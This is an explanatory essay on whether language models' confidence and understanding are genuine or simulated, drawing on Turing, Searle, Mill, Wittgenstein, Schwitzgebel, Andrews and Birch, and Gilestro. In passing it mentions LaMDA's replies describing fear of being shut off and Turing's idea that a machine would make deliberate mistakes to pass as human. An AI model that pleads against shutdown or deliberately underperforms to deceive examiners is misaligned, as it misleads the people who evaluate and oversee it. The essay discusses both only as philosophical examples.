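# Genuine and Simulated Confidence and Understanding: What Can Be Known of Humans and Machines

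## What do "genuine" and "simulated" confidence and understanding mean?

Confidence is a system's estimate of how likely its own answer or belief is to be correct. Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject relate to each other, which people usually show by explaining the subject, applying it and extending it to new cases. Teachers and psychologists have long ascribed both to people, and researchers now ascribe them to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A common reply is that a machine only simulates what a person really has. Nobody can inspect either state directly, in a person or in a machine, so the dispute depends on what observers can infer from behaviour, reports and measurements. It also depends on what exactly a machine is supposed to lack if it only simulates these states.

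In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a behavioural test, in which an observer tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text messages. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected that a person could answer messages in Chinese by following a rule book, and seem to understand them, without understanding any Chinese.

Suppose a physics student and a language model are each asked how far a stone falls in the first three seconds after being dropped from a tall tower. Each answers "about 44 metres", which is right if one ignores air resistance, and adds "I'm 90% sure". Their words are identical, so anyone who calls the student's state genuine and the model's simulated must mean that they differ in some other way. Perhaps the student worked out the distance and the model reproduced it from textbooks. Perhaps the student's 90%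 reflects the chance of an arithmetic mistake, while the model's is a phrase that tends to follow answers of this sort. Perhaps the student feels sure and the model feels nothing. These are different claims, and the first two could be wrong about the student, who may have memorised a table the night before and may say "90%" about everything.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability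 of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's ratings of its output. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than just adding a filter on top of them. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The weights stay fixed while people use the model.

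To generate text, a program picks one token, typically at random with the probabilities as weights, appends it to the sequence, feeds the whole sequence back in and repeats. For convenience, engineers usually work with the logarithm of each probability, called the token log-probability. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and one with probability 0.8 has about −0.22. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words with probability 0.8 each. The words' joint probability is about 0.000014, and computers can round numbers that small down to zero, whereas the logarithm is a manageable −11.2.

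The model's answer about the stone involves two numbers that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that the network gave to "44" as the next token. The other is the "90" in "I'm 90% sure", which is also text drawn from its own distribution and might be "95" on another run. Nothing in the procedure forces the two to agree. The probability of the token "44" is also not the probability that the stone falls 44 metres. The token's probability would be lower if the sentence could just as well have continued with "forty-four", even if the model were equally good at physics. Keeling and Street make the general point that output probabilities attach to tokens, not to the propositions that confidence is about.

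### Confidence as estimate, words and feeling

Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least three things. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) defines it as a person's degree of belief in the likely success of their own mental operations, and also describes it as "a feeling of surety". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) treats it as an overt expression of a broader internal uncertainty. *Confidence as Bayesian Probability* (Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen, 2015) starts from a psychological definition in which confidence "relies on a subjective feeling", and proposes treating it as a probability instead.

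The estimate is the probability that an answer is correct, given the evidence the system has and the answer it chose. Meyniel and colleagues use the example of judging whether a bar tilts clockwise or counter-clockwise. If the visual evidence makes clockwise 70% likely, the best choice is "clockwise", and confidence in that choice is 0.7. A system can have this estimate and act on it without stating it. Steyvers and Peters report that rats wait longer for a food reward after decisions in which they have more confidence, and that this pattern closely matches the explicit ratings humans give.

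People's words can understate or overstate their estimates. A modest student with an estimate of 0.9 might say "maybe 70%", and a candidate at a job interview might claim more confidence than their estimate supports. Feelings can also differ from the estimate, and a person may act on a sound estimate while feeling little. Because the estimate is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, "confidence" without a qualifier should refer to the estimate.

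Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and Keeling and Street distinguish two views of what a credence is. On the mentalist view, it is a real state inside the agent that helps to cause its behaviour. On the behaviourist view, common in economics, it is a construct that a theorist derives from the agent's choices, and any agent whose choices are suitably consistent has credences by definition. The complaint that a machine merely simulates confidence hardly applies on the behaviourist view, because there is no hidden state for the machine to lack. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who measure confidence in language models mean the mentalist kind, because they present their measurements as insight into the model's processing, and a construct with no causal role could not provide that. This seems right, so the complaint deserves an answer.

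### Understanding as ability, inner model and felt grasp

The ambiguity is greater for understanding, because people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, show this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances for a finite set of times. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. The formula ignores air friction, which affects the measurements, so on a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%. One scientist concludes from the scores that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance that generates the data, and regards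 the score as only indirect evidence of understanding.

The scientist who goes by the score takes understanding to be an ability, although few people who hold this view would rely on a single test. If the question is how far the stone falls in 2.5 seconds, and the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. Philosophers who favour ability often ask for answers to "what if things had been different?" questions. A student who has grasped the formula can work out that on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the three-second fall would be about 7 metres. The difficulty is that an ability always covers more cases than anyone has tested, so somebody has to decide how far good answers on the tested cases can be generalised to the others.

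The scientist who prefers EQUATION takes understanding to be an internal representation of how things depend on one another. This view explains what is wrong with the table, but it also has a problem, because a representation may go unused. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Many accounts therefore combine the two views, so that understanding requires a representation that is put to use.

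In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) observes that scientists and laypeople alike treat the feeling of understanding, the "aha", as a cue that an explanation is good, but argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Some philosophers give experience a larger role. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may seem to understand the fact better, or differently, after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. It is hard to say whether the gain lies in the experience itself or in the better mental model it leaves behind. In the case of falling stones, though, a student who can do everything described above but feels no "aha" has not obviously missed anything.

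### What the charge of simulation can mean

These distinctions make it possible to separate three charges that often travel under the one word "simulated".

One charge is that the report has no matching inner state. On this view, the model prints "I'm 90% sure" because people write such things after physics answers, and nothing inside it estimates the chance of being right. Experiments can test this charge more directly than the others. Checking whether the model is calibrated, that is, whether about 90% of the answers it marks "90%" are correct, is not enough, because a model could pass "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", as Stephanie Lin and colleagues warn in a passage quoted by Keeling and Street. A better test would use questions on which imitation and a real estimate would give different numbers, such as questions that people find easy and this particular model often gets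 wrong. Imitation would still produce "90%" on these questions, while a report based on the model's own chance of being right would be lower. Researchers can also look for an internal quantity that tracks correctness, change it, and see whether the stated number changes. The same tests would also detect the student who says "90%" about everything.

Other critics accept that the system has the inner state but object that it works by the wrong mechanism. LOOK-UP is the clearest example. Language models face a well-known complaint of this kind, which Keller and Eisenmann quote from David Leslie: they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Sometimes the objection is to the system's history rather than how it works now, since the model has only ever processed text, while the student has dropped things. (Some philosophers answer that the model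 inherits a connection to stones from the people who wrote the text.) Testing the system on new cases and examining its internals both help to show which mechanism it uses. But even if they showed this beyond doubt, concluding that the system does not understand would require a further premise, such as "nothing that only retrieves stored answers understands". Such a bridging premise links an observable or structural fact to a mental state, and no measurement of the model alone can establish it. Keeling and Street face the same problem with confidence. To say that a brain and a computer chip both have credences, one must accept that different physical materials can realise the same kind of mental state. Someone who rejects that will say that the model has at best some other, similar state, whatever the experiments find.

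The third charge is that the state functions properly but nothing is experienced. A critic who makes this charge already accepts the test results and the mechanism, so more evidence of either kind will not answer it. Only a theory that ties experience to something measurable could, and Chen and colleagues note that no account of subjective experience or of how to measure it is widely accepted. It is also unclear how much the charge would show if it were true. Keeling and Street point out that one can hold that credences are computational states which a language model might have, yet deny that the model has any experiences. If confidence is the estimate, a lack of feeling does not make it fake. The charge is stronger for subjects such as love or grief, where experience may be the only way to acquire the understanding. Even there, Chen and colleagues suspect that the experience causes the understanding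 but is not part of it.

In practice, people mix the charges. Lin credits current models with functional understanding in bounded domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin denies them human-like, experiential understanding because they lack a body, lasting learning while in use and a stable internal state. Those are facts about mechanism, but the conclusion is at least partly about experience. There may be a good argument linking the two, but it needs a further premise, so a reader can accept the facts and still reject the conclusion.

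### The access problem

Whichever charge is made, an observer has only outward evidence of another system's confidence or understanding and must infer the state from it. This is the access problem, a narrower relative of the philosophical problem of other minds, the question of what justifies believing that anyone besides oneself has a mind. It applies to the student as much as to the model. In one respect the student is harder to study, because researchers can record every number inside a language model, whereas a brain scan, as Keller and Eisenmann note, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point. Even with a complete record of the numbers, researchers must still determine which of them constitute the model's confidence.

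People who find this unsatisfying sometimes ask for direct verification. One possibility is to be the system in question and notice the state from within. An examiner cannot do that for the student, and learns what the student notices only through the student's report. Another possibility is an instrument that measures confidence in brains or networks. To build one, somebody must first find a signal that correlates with confidence, by recording many signals while people or models answer questions and keeping those that line up with right answers, bets or stated certainty. The instrument's readings would then get their meaning from the behaviour they were supposed to replace.

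The remaining possibility is to define the state as a pattern of behaviour, so that anyone who observes the behaviour observes the state. This nearly works for understanding if understanding is purely an ability. But an examiner sees only a handful of answers, and the ability also covers questions that nobody has asked.

That leaves inference, which is not in itself a problem. Physicists accept particles they cannot see because those particles best explain what they can see, and Keeling and Street apply the same reasoning to credences in language models. Some models can navigate a simulated space from text commands and then describe it accurately. Internal states that represent degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might sensitivity to statistical patterns in language. In 2024 Keeling and Street judged the evidence inconclusive, because credences were a plausible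 explanation but nobody had yet shown that they were the best one.

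## What entitles us to say that another person understands, and does it carry over to machines?

A teacher who hears the physics student explain why the stone falls 44 metres, and then watches the student work out the same fall on the Moon, will normally conclude that the student understands. Hardly anyone thinks this is a mistake, but philosophers disagree about what justifies the conclusion. The disagreement matters for machines because some of the proposed justifications depend on the student being human and others don't. *The Problem of Other AI Minds* (Babic and Wilson, 2026) reviews the main justifications and argues that none of them extends to AI systems. The paper is about consciousness, so whether its argument also works for confidence and understanding is a separate question.

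### Arguing from one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known justification for believing that other people have feelings in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). Mill noticed that in his own case, something regularly happens to his body, then he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. In other people he could observe only the first and last steps. He inferred the feeling because other people have bodies like his and show outward signs which, he wrote, "in my own case I know by experience to be caused by feelings". A teacher could reason about a student's confidence in the same way. The teacher slows down and reaches for a calculator when unsure of a sum, so a student who does the same is probably unsure too.

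The usual complaint is that this generalises from one case. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) how anyone could "generalize the one case so irresponsibly". Mill could reply that the sequence has held thousands of times in his life. But all of those observations come from one person, so they are rather weak evidence about other people.

Understanding also poses a problem at the starting point. Mill could at least notice his own feelings, but it is much less clear that people can notice their own understanding, as opposed to a feeling of having understood. Wittgenstein discusses a pupil who watches someone write down a series of numbers and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. A formula may have occurred to the pupil, or he may have felt a kind of relief, but either could happen to someone who then continues the series wrongly, and most people would say that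 such a person had not understood after all. So the teacher has fewer certain examples of the middle step from their own life than Mill had for pain. Confidence is in between, since people notice how sure they feel but may not notice the estimate itself.

### Arguing to the best explanation

Another justification does not rely on the teacher's own case. The teacher lists the facts and the possible explanations, then accepts the explanation that is best overall, considering criteria such as simplicity and fit with established science. The student may understand how distance depends on time, may have memorised a table, or may be getting answers from a friend through an earpiece. These explanations lead to different predictions. A student who memorised a table for whole seconds won't be able to give the distance at 2.5 seconds, and a student who relies on an earpiece won't be able to answer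 once the teacher takes it away.

The method also works for confidence. Suppose the student bets more on answers that turn out to be right and goes back to check the ones that turn out to be wrong. An internal estimate of how likely each answer is to be right would explain both habits. But the student might just trust short questions, which happen to be easier on this exam. The teacher can test this by setting some short, hard questions.

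Babic and Wilson think that inference to the best explanation plausibly succeeds in showing that other humans and some animals are conscious. If nobody else were conscious, people would have to give up many well-supported claims, including neuroscientific findings about how brain activity correlates with experience. But the method can lead to a false conclusion when the true explanation is not among those considered. Teachers have centuries of experience with how students produce answers, honestly or otherwise, while nobody has that much experience with language models, so an observer is more likely to overlook an explanation for a model's answers.

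### Denying that the state is hidden

Both arguments assume that understanding lies behind the behaviour and that observers must infer it. Several twentieth-century philosophers rejected this assumption.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is a large set of dispositions, and that people who look for it behind intelligent performances mistake what kind of thing it is. Someone who understands chess is disposed to make sensible moves, spot blunders, follow someone else's game and explain a trap. Ryle thought one good move proves little. A drunk player may stumble on the move that ruins an opponent's plan, but spectators will call it luck if most of the player's other moves break the rules. They judge by watching more chess, not by looking for a hidden event that accompanied the good move. On this view, confidence, too, is a disposition to bet, act without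 checking and hold one's ground when someone objects. Saying "90%" is only one of many ways to show it. This view doesn't exclude machines, but a machine would have to show the whole range of dispositions, not only the verbal ones.

Wittgenstein was explaining how words get their meaning when he wrote that an "inner process" needs "outward criteria", meaning signs that people learn as part of learning the word. A child learns what "understand" means from cases in which people explain things and solve new problems. Someone who has watched a pupil do all this needs a particular reason, such as evidence of cheating, to doubt that the pupil understands. Because these criteria developed among humans, it is unclear how they apply to anything else. Wittgenstein remarked that people say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024)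 develops this thought for AI. If a community lives alongside artificial agents, takes expert advice, debates the matter at length and comes to treat them as conscious, as some people have come to treat octopuses, then on Shanahan's approach "that is all that needs to be said". This is less satisfying for understanding, because a community's decision about what to call a system that answers physics questions will not affect whether the system gets the next one right.

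John McDowell went further in "Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge" (1982). Suppose one person is in pain and shows it, and another pretends so well that an onlooker can't tell the difference. McDowell argued that the onlooker may still perceive that the first person is in pain, while the second presents only an appearance of it. He rejected the conclusion, drawn by many philosophers, that the onlooker sees only behaviour in both cases and has to infer the rest. By the same reasoning, a teacher can hear in a student's explanation that the student understands. If McDowell is right, the access problem is less severe for people than it seems. But his view gives little help with an unfamiliar system, because we don't yet know whether it is a genuine case or a pretence. An onlooker who has reason to suspect pretence should check before claiming to perceive understanding.

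### Babic and Wilson's case against extending these answers to AI

Babic and Wilson distinguish three versions of the problem of other minds. In the sceptical version, the question is whether anyone can rule out a scenario in which everything looks the same but nobody else is conscious. In the justificatory version, we assume that people are right to think each other conscious and ask what procedure makes them right. In the categorical version, we assume nothing about the entity and look for a procedure that could establish whether it is conscious. They choose the categorical version for AI, which is sensible because there is no settled verdict about AI to justify.

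Babic and Wilson object to the argument from analogy on the grounds that an AI system has no body like a human's. Many computers can run the same model at once, the hardware may be widely spread out, and nobody has associated any part of it with consciousness. The system's behaviour does resemble human behaviour, but this is evidence of a mind only if the two might have the same kind of cause. If Mill had believed that a hidden puppeteer was moving another person's limbs, the likeness to his own movements would have been no evidence of that person's feelings. Babic and Wilson think that the design of language models similarly undermines the evidence from their behaviour, because developers built them to imitate human language by a process unlike the one through which people acquire it.

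Babic and Wilson argue that current methods can't establish a machine's internal organisation, which a defender of the analogy might appeal to. They imagine a program that rejects Henry, a college applicant with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 1200. An analyst may discover that a score of 1400 or an average of 3.9 would have got Henry in, but indefinitely many different programs would behave this way. This criticism is fair for methods that vary the inputs or fit a simpler model to the outputs. Their survey omits experiments that change a network's internal activity and record the effects, which are harder to dismiss on these grounds. They also describe a network's weights as changing continuously, which is not true of a language model in ordinary use.

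In their view, inference to the best explanation also gives no reason to think AI systems are conscious. The facts to explain are that AI systems can hold conversations, that they sometimes answer "yes" when asked whether they are sentient, and that some people treat them as conscious. Training on human text explains the first two, and the human tendency to anthropomorphise explains the third, so consciousness isn't needed to explain any of them. Neuroscientific theories of consciousness don't provide a reason either, because all the evidence for them comes from creatures with brains. A function that accompanies consciousness when neurons carry it out may not be sufficient for consciousness by itself.

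They deny that their argument shows AI systems are not conscious, since an entity could be conscious without resembling humans at all. More importantly, they hold that introspection outranks every indirect method, so if an AI system found by introspection that it was conscious, this would overturn any outsider's conclusion that it wasn't. Since outsiders never have that evidence, they can't establish consciousness or its absence.

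### How much of this applies to confidence and understanding

The last step does not carry over, because introspection isn't the highest authority on whether someone understands free fall, even if it may be on whether they are in pain. A student may sincerely report understanding free fall and then be unable to say what would happen if gravity were twice as strong, and a teacher who discovers this can rightly overrule the student's report. The same goes for confidence as an estimate, where we can rightly go by a person's bets over what they say about feeling sure. So we have no general reason to think that outsiders can't get the decisive evidence about these states.

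Outsiders can therefore sometimes also establish that understanding is absent. For instance, anyone who examines a stored table of distances can see that it lacks part of what understanding free fall involves. Real systems are harder to judge, but the difficulty is practical.

The facts to explain are also different. Training to imitate human dialogue explains well why a model answers "yes" to a question about sentience, since people write that sort of thing, but it explains poorly why the model correctly solves a physics problem that nobody has written down. To imitate a competent physicist on a new problem, the model needs some way of getting the answer, and "it is imitating" doesn't specify that way. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) distinguishes explanations that compete from those that describe the same processes in different words.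 Future neuroscientists might explain a woman's answers entirely in terms of her brain, and their explanation would not compete with one that mentioned her consciousness if both described the same processes. Similarly, "the network computes the next token from these weights" competes with "the network represents how distance depends on time" only if the computation works without such a representation, as a stored table would.

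The point about the hidden puppeteer, by contrast, applies fully to machines. If a friend gives the student answers through an earpiece, those answers are evidence of the friend's understanding. For a language model, the obvious candidates for puppeteer are the people who wrote the training text. When the model repeats a worked solution from a textbook, the credit may well belong to the textbook's author. This suspicion is weaker when the problem is really new, because no author supplied the solution.

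### Should training on human text count against a machine's behaviour?

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) explains why imitation weakens evidence. In the textbook version of one example, the viceroy butterfly has nearly the same wing pattern as the toxic monarch. Predators treat the pattern as a sign of toxicity and avoid both. The viceroy has the pattern because of how predators react to it, not because the viceroy is toxic. In general, mimicry involves an original whose visible feature indicates some further fact, a receiver who relies on that connection, and a mimic whose similar feature exists because of the receiver's reaction. An observer who knows this can no longer infer the further fact from the feature. For example, nobody thinks a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on intends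 to greet anyone.

In Schwitzgebel and Pober's language-model example, someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of California and it answers "Sacramento". From a person, this answer would be good evidence of knowing the capital. They hold that it isn't good evidence from ChatGPT, at least without further argument, because pretraining rewards only a match with human text. If the capital moved but the texts stayed the same, the model would still answer "Sacramento", and different texts would have led to a different answer even with the capital unchanged.

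This test proves less than it seems. Most people who know that Sacramento is California's capital learned it from a book, a teacher or a map. If those sources had all been wrong, these people would be wrong too, yet nobody concludes that they merely mimic knowledge. Schwitzgebel and Pober contrast the model with a child who hears the made-up word "blicket", sees the object and repeats the word because the child knows what it refers to. That difference is real for words a child learns with the object present, but it is much smaller for state capitals or for most of what a physics student knows about the Moon.

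They also concede that training after pretraining can reward a model for correct answers and successful actions, and that to this extent the model is no longer a pure mimic. They think mimicry still explains the core of what language models do, but they allow that a mimic may come to have what it imitates, because having it can be the easiest way to keep up the appearance. For example, the obvious way to act over a long period as if one had a memory is to have one. How far this goes depends on how demanding the receiver is. A child is happy with the toy, but a physicist who keeps setting new problems is much harder to satisfy without some working grasp of physics. They say themselves that the mimicry argument is only a reason not to infer the real thing from the appearance, and that it leaves open whether the model has it.

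The argument does explain why two systems that behave alike may deserve different treatment. Schwitzgebel and Pober would by default regard a spacefaring alien as conscious. They assume that sophisticated behaviour has evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans were the only such species with experiences. They drop this default for a robot designed to resemble humans. The alien and the robot might be the same in every way that matters, but the observer's evidence about how the robot's behaviour came about points to another explanation for it.

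*To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand It in Animals* (Andrews and Birch 2023) reaches a similar result from research on animals. Scientists who want to know whether an animal feels pain look for several markers. An animal may tend its wounds, or give up something it values to avoid a noxious stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. Many such markers together make pain the best explanation. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the language model LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off. From a human this would be strong evidence of feeling. But LaMDA was trained on text full of descriptions of fear that people find believable, and Andrews and Birch argue that its statements therefore lose their value as evidence. They call this the gaming problem, and it does not require any intention to deceive. It also arises with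 nonverbal behaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes a pained face when pressed, so that doctors can practise examining people.

Octopuses and crabs don't raise this problem, because they have not learned from human text which behaviour people find convincing. This gives Andrews and Birch a reason to treat animals and language models differently that doesn't depend on what they are made of. They would take pain markers seriously in a robot that ran a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain.

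The gaming problem is much worse for some kinds of evidence than for others. A plea not to be switched off persuades by its wording, which a language model can copy from its training text. It can copy the phrase "I'm 90% sure" just as easily. A clear general explanation of gravity is slightly better evidence, but there are thousands of those to copy. A correct numerical answer to a new problem is stronger evidence because it has to agree with the physics, not just with what people find plausible. Stated confidence is therefore about the weakest evidence from a language model, unless it tracks the model's own accuracy in cases where imitation would not.

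### Withholding the text

If human text spoils the evidence, one could try keeping it away from the machine. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed this for consciousness in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?* in 2017. Their AI Consciousness Test starts by "boxing in" a system so that it can't learn about minds or neuroscience from people. Examiners then ask whether it conceives of itself as anything other than its physical self. Later they discuss ideas such as life after death or two minds swapping bodies, and at the hardest level they check whether the system invents such ideas unprompted. Schneider and Turner think humans grasp these ideas easily because they have experiences, and that a system without experiences would be baffled by them. They treat passing as sufficient evidence of consciousness, but think failing shows little, since an infant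 would fail too.

The practical difficulty is that the system must know enough language to take part, and language is full of references to minds. Babic and Wilson find that three words in the opening question, "conceives", "physical" and "self", already involve the concept of consciousness. If developers removed all texts that involve this concept, they would lose most of literature, history and psychology, and too little would be left to train a capable model.

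Udell and Schwitzgebel grant for the sake of argument that someone could run such a test, but they raise what they call the audience problem. People who want the test worry that a system could behave convincingly while having the wrong internal structure, and that might also be true of a boxed system that passed. Passing therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who has this worry, and people who don't have it have no need to box the system. They write in a shorter piece for Nautilus that only examiners with "specifically middling skepticism" would find the result informative.

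Moderate scepticism about whether models understand is common and reasonable. Many people doubt a model's understanding because they suspect it has seen the answer before. They would accept a good performance on material it can't have seen, which is much easier to arrange than training text that never mentions minds. An examiner can write a new problem, or invent a law of gravity in which the force weakens with distance in some unusual way and ask how far a stone would drop. Such tests would fail to persuade only those critics who hold that no text-trained system could understand, whatever it did. Their objection doesn't depend on where the answers came from, so better control of the training text won't answer it.

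### Gilestro's mimicry trap

Evidence from outside an interaction can bear on whether someone understands without being metaphysical, as when a teacher finds a copy of the exam in a student's bag. Some authors nevertheless think that any discounting of a machine's behaviour is unprincipled. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that anyone who is agnostic about a machine whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's should be agnostic about humans too, because any difference in treatment would have to come from metaphysical commitments outside the interaction. This argument overlooks ordinary evidence like the teacher's.

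Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, makes a more careful complaint, about intelligence rather than consciousness. Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, describes a pattern with three parts. An observer is committed in advance to the view that some kind of entity lacks a capacity. The entity then does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else. The observer reclassifies it as imitation, and the commitment survives. Gilestro accepts that each part can be legitimate on its own. The trap closes when no possible evidence could change the observer's mind. To detect it, Gilestro offers seven tests:

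| Test | Question for the sceptic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | None would |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality unobservable? | The outputs match, but an "essence" is lacking |
| Ontological precedence | Does the verdict follow from what the entity is? | The evidence makes no difference to it |
| Consistency | Would you judge a human this way? | Machines face a different standard |
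| Goal-post | Have the criteria moved? | A benchmark stops counting once a machine passes it |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works or to what it does? | The process cancels the performance |
| Contamination | Does learning disqualify? | Training data count against a machine, education does not count against a person |

In Gilestro's view, failing any of the first three is enough for a diagnosis. The other four indicate a trap only when a sceptic uses such moves indiscriminately, since a particular complaint about contamination or a flawed benchmark may be correct. Gilestro also sets three conditions for a fair criterion. It must describe a test that someone could run, it must count equally for a human or animal who met it, and the sceptic must set it before the results come in.

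Gilestro takes some examples from the history of research on animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour in advance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the related error of judging animals against an inflated picture of what humans do. In a 2017 experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen used, so they had not simply copied the movement. Gilestro reports that sceptics have still responded to each such finding by insisting that insects act by reflex.

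One example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical poetry in her teens. Printers there refused her work in 1772 because they did not believe that she had written it. According to Gilestro, who draws on the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her on the classics, a test white poets did not have to take, and then signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her work. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet", and called the compositions "published under her name" "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing at issue with language models is comparable to the wrong done to enslaved people.

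Gilestro reads Jefferson as conceding that Phillis Wheatley's poems were good but denying that there was a poet behind them. Jefferson's words don't quite support this reading. He called the poems "below the dignity of criticism", which sounds like a low opinion of the poems themselves, and he gave no reasons. He is therefore a better example of a judge who will not examine the evidence than of one who accepts the performance and calls it imitation. The printers' doubt is closer to the modern argument about training data, because they wanted to know where the poems came from. Evidence can settle that question, but it was insulting to ask it of her and not of others.

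The parallel with animals is also weaker because language models, unlike bees, have been trained on text about what people find intelligent. Gilestro recognises that origins can matter, and imagines finding a familiar language model on an extraterrestrial probe, with its history missing. Many people would then rate its intelligence more highly than they do now. Gilestro grants that this need not be inconsistent, because a system's history is real evidence about what it does, but disputes how much that history should count once there is plenty of evidence about behaviour and internal mechanisms.

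### When a different standard is justified

The same standard can give different weight to the same answer from a person and from a machine. In both cases, an observer should ask how likely the evidence would be if the person or machine did not understand.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a teacher puts the chance that a student understands at 50%. A student who understands would solve a certain problem 95% of the time, and one who doesn't would solve it 5% of the time. After a correct solution, the teacher should put the chance at 95%. Now suppose that a language model solves the same problem, but the problem and its solution appear in its training text, so the model would get it right 90% of the time without understanding. The correct solution should raise the teacher's estimate only from 50% to about 51%. The estimate should also be about 51% for a student who saw the exam paper the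 night before. If the teacher sets a new problem that neither the model nor the student could solve from memory more than 5% of the time, a correct solution is equally strong evidence of understanding for both.

It is therefore reasonable to discount answers that a model could have copied, to give little weight to its hedges and declarations, and to be slower to generalise from its exam results than from a person's. Long experience shows that people who can pass a law exam usually have many related abilities, but for a model, somebody has to check those abilities separately. All these differences in treatment shrink as the relevant evidence comes in, which is a good sign that they are based on evidence.

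In other cases, critics hold models to a different standard than people regardless of the evidence. A critic may accept that a problem is new, that the model solved it and varied the solution correctly, and that the same performance would show that a student understands, yet dismiss it because the model learned from text, even though the student did too. Saying that the model lacks "real" understanding doesn't justify this unless the critic can name something that a system with real understanding would do or contain and the model does not. Another critic may demand that the model rule out every conceivable form of imitation, which no student could do.

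Gilestro's tests identify these moves well, but the test of ontological precedence is too strict. The claim that a stored table of distances can't understand gravity follows from what a table is, yet it is sensible because one can say what the table fails to do and why. Objections of this type to language models might also be sound. Gilestro lists several that deserve an answer, including that a model's words have no connection to perception and action, and that next-token prediction produces a simulator of discourse instead of a participant in it. A critic who makes such an objection relies on a bridging premise, and has to defend that premise without assuming the conclusion it is meant to support.

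## Can correct behaviour prove that a system understands?

People who credit machines with understanding rely on bridging premises, as their critics do. Someone who says that a system understands because it answers well assumes that answering well enough is sufficient for understanding. If that were always true, behaviour could prove understanding, and asking enough questions could overcome the access problem. People usually trace the assumption to Alan Turing, although he was trying to avoid questions about what understanding is.

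### Turing's test and the objection from consciousness

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from a party game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing considered the question "can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he asked instead whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing hides looks and voices but leaves the interrogator free to ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent takes about 30 seconds over the sum and is wrong by 100. The error may be deliberate, since Turing says later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose so that its accuracy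 didn't give it away.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Language models have now met this standard. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that interrogators who chatted for five minutes with a person and a model took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, when it had instructions to play a human character. But Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test. A model can pass in friendly conversation with an ordinary person and fail under aggressive probing by an expert who knows what such systems tend to lack, a distinction Rapaport takes from Daniel Dennett.

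In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". This objection interested Turing most. He replied that, taken to the extreme, it means that the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. People instead follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

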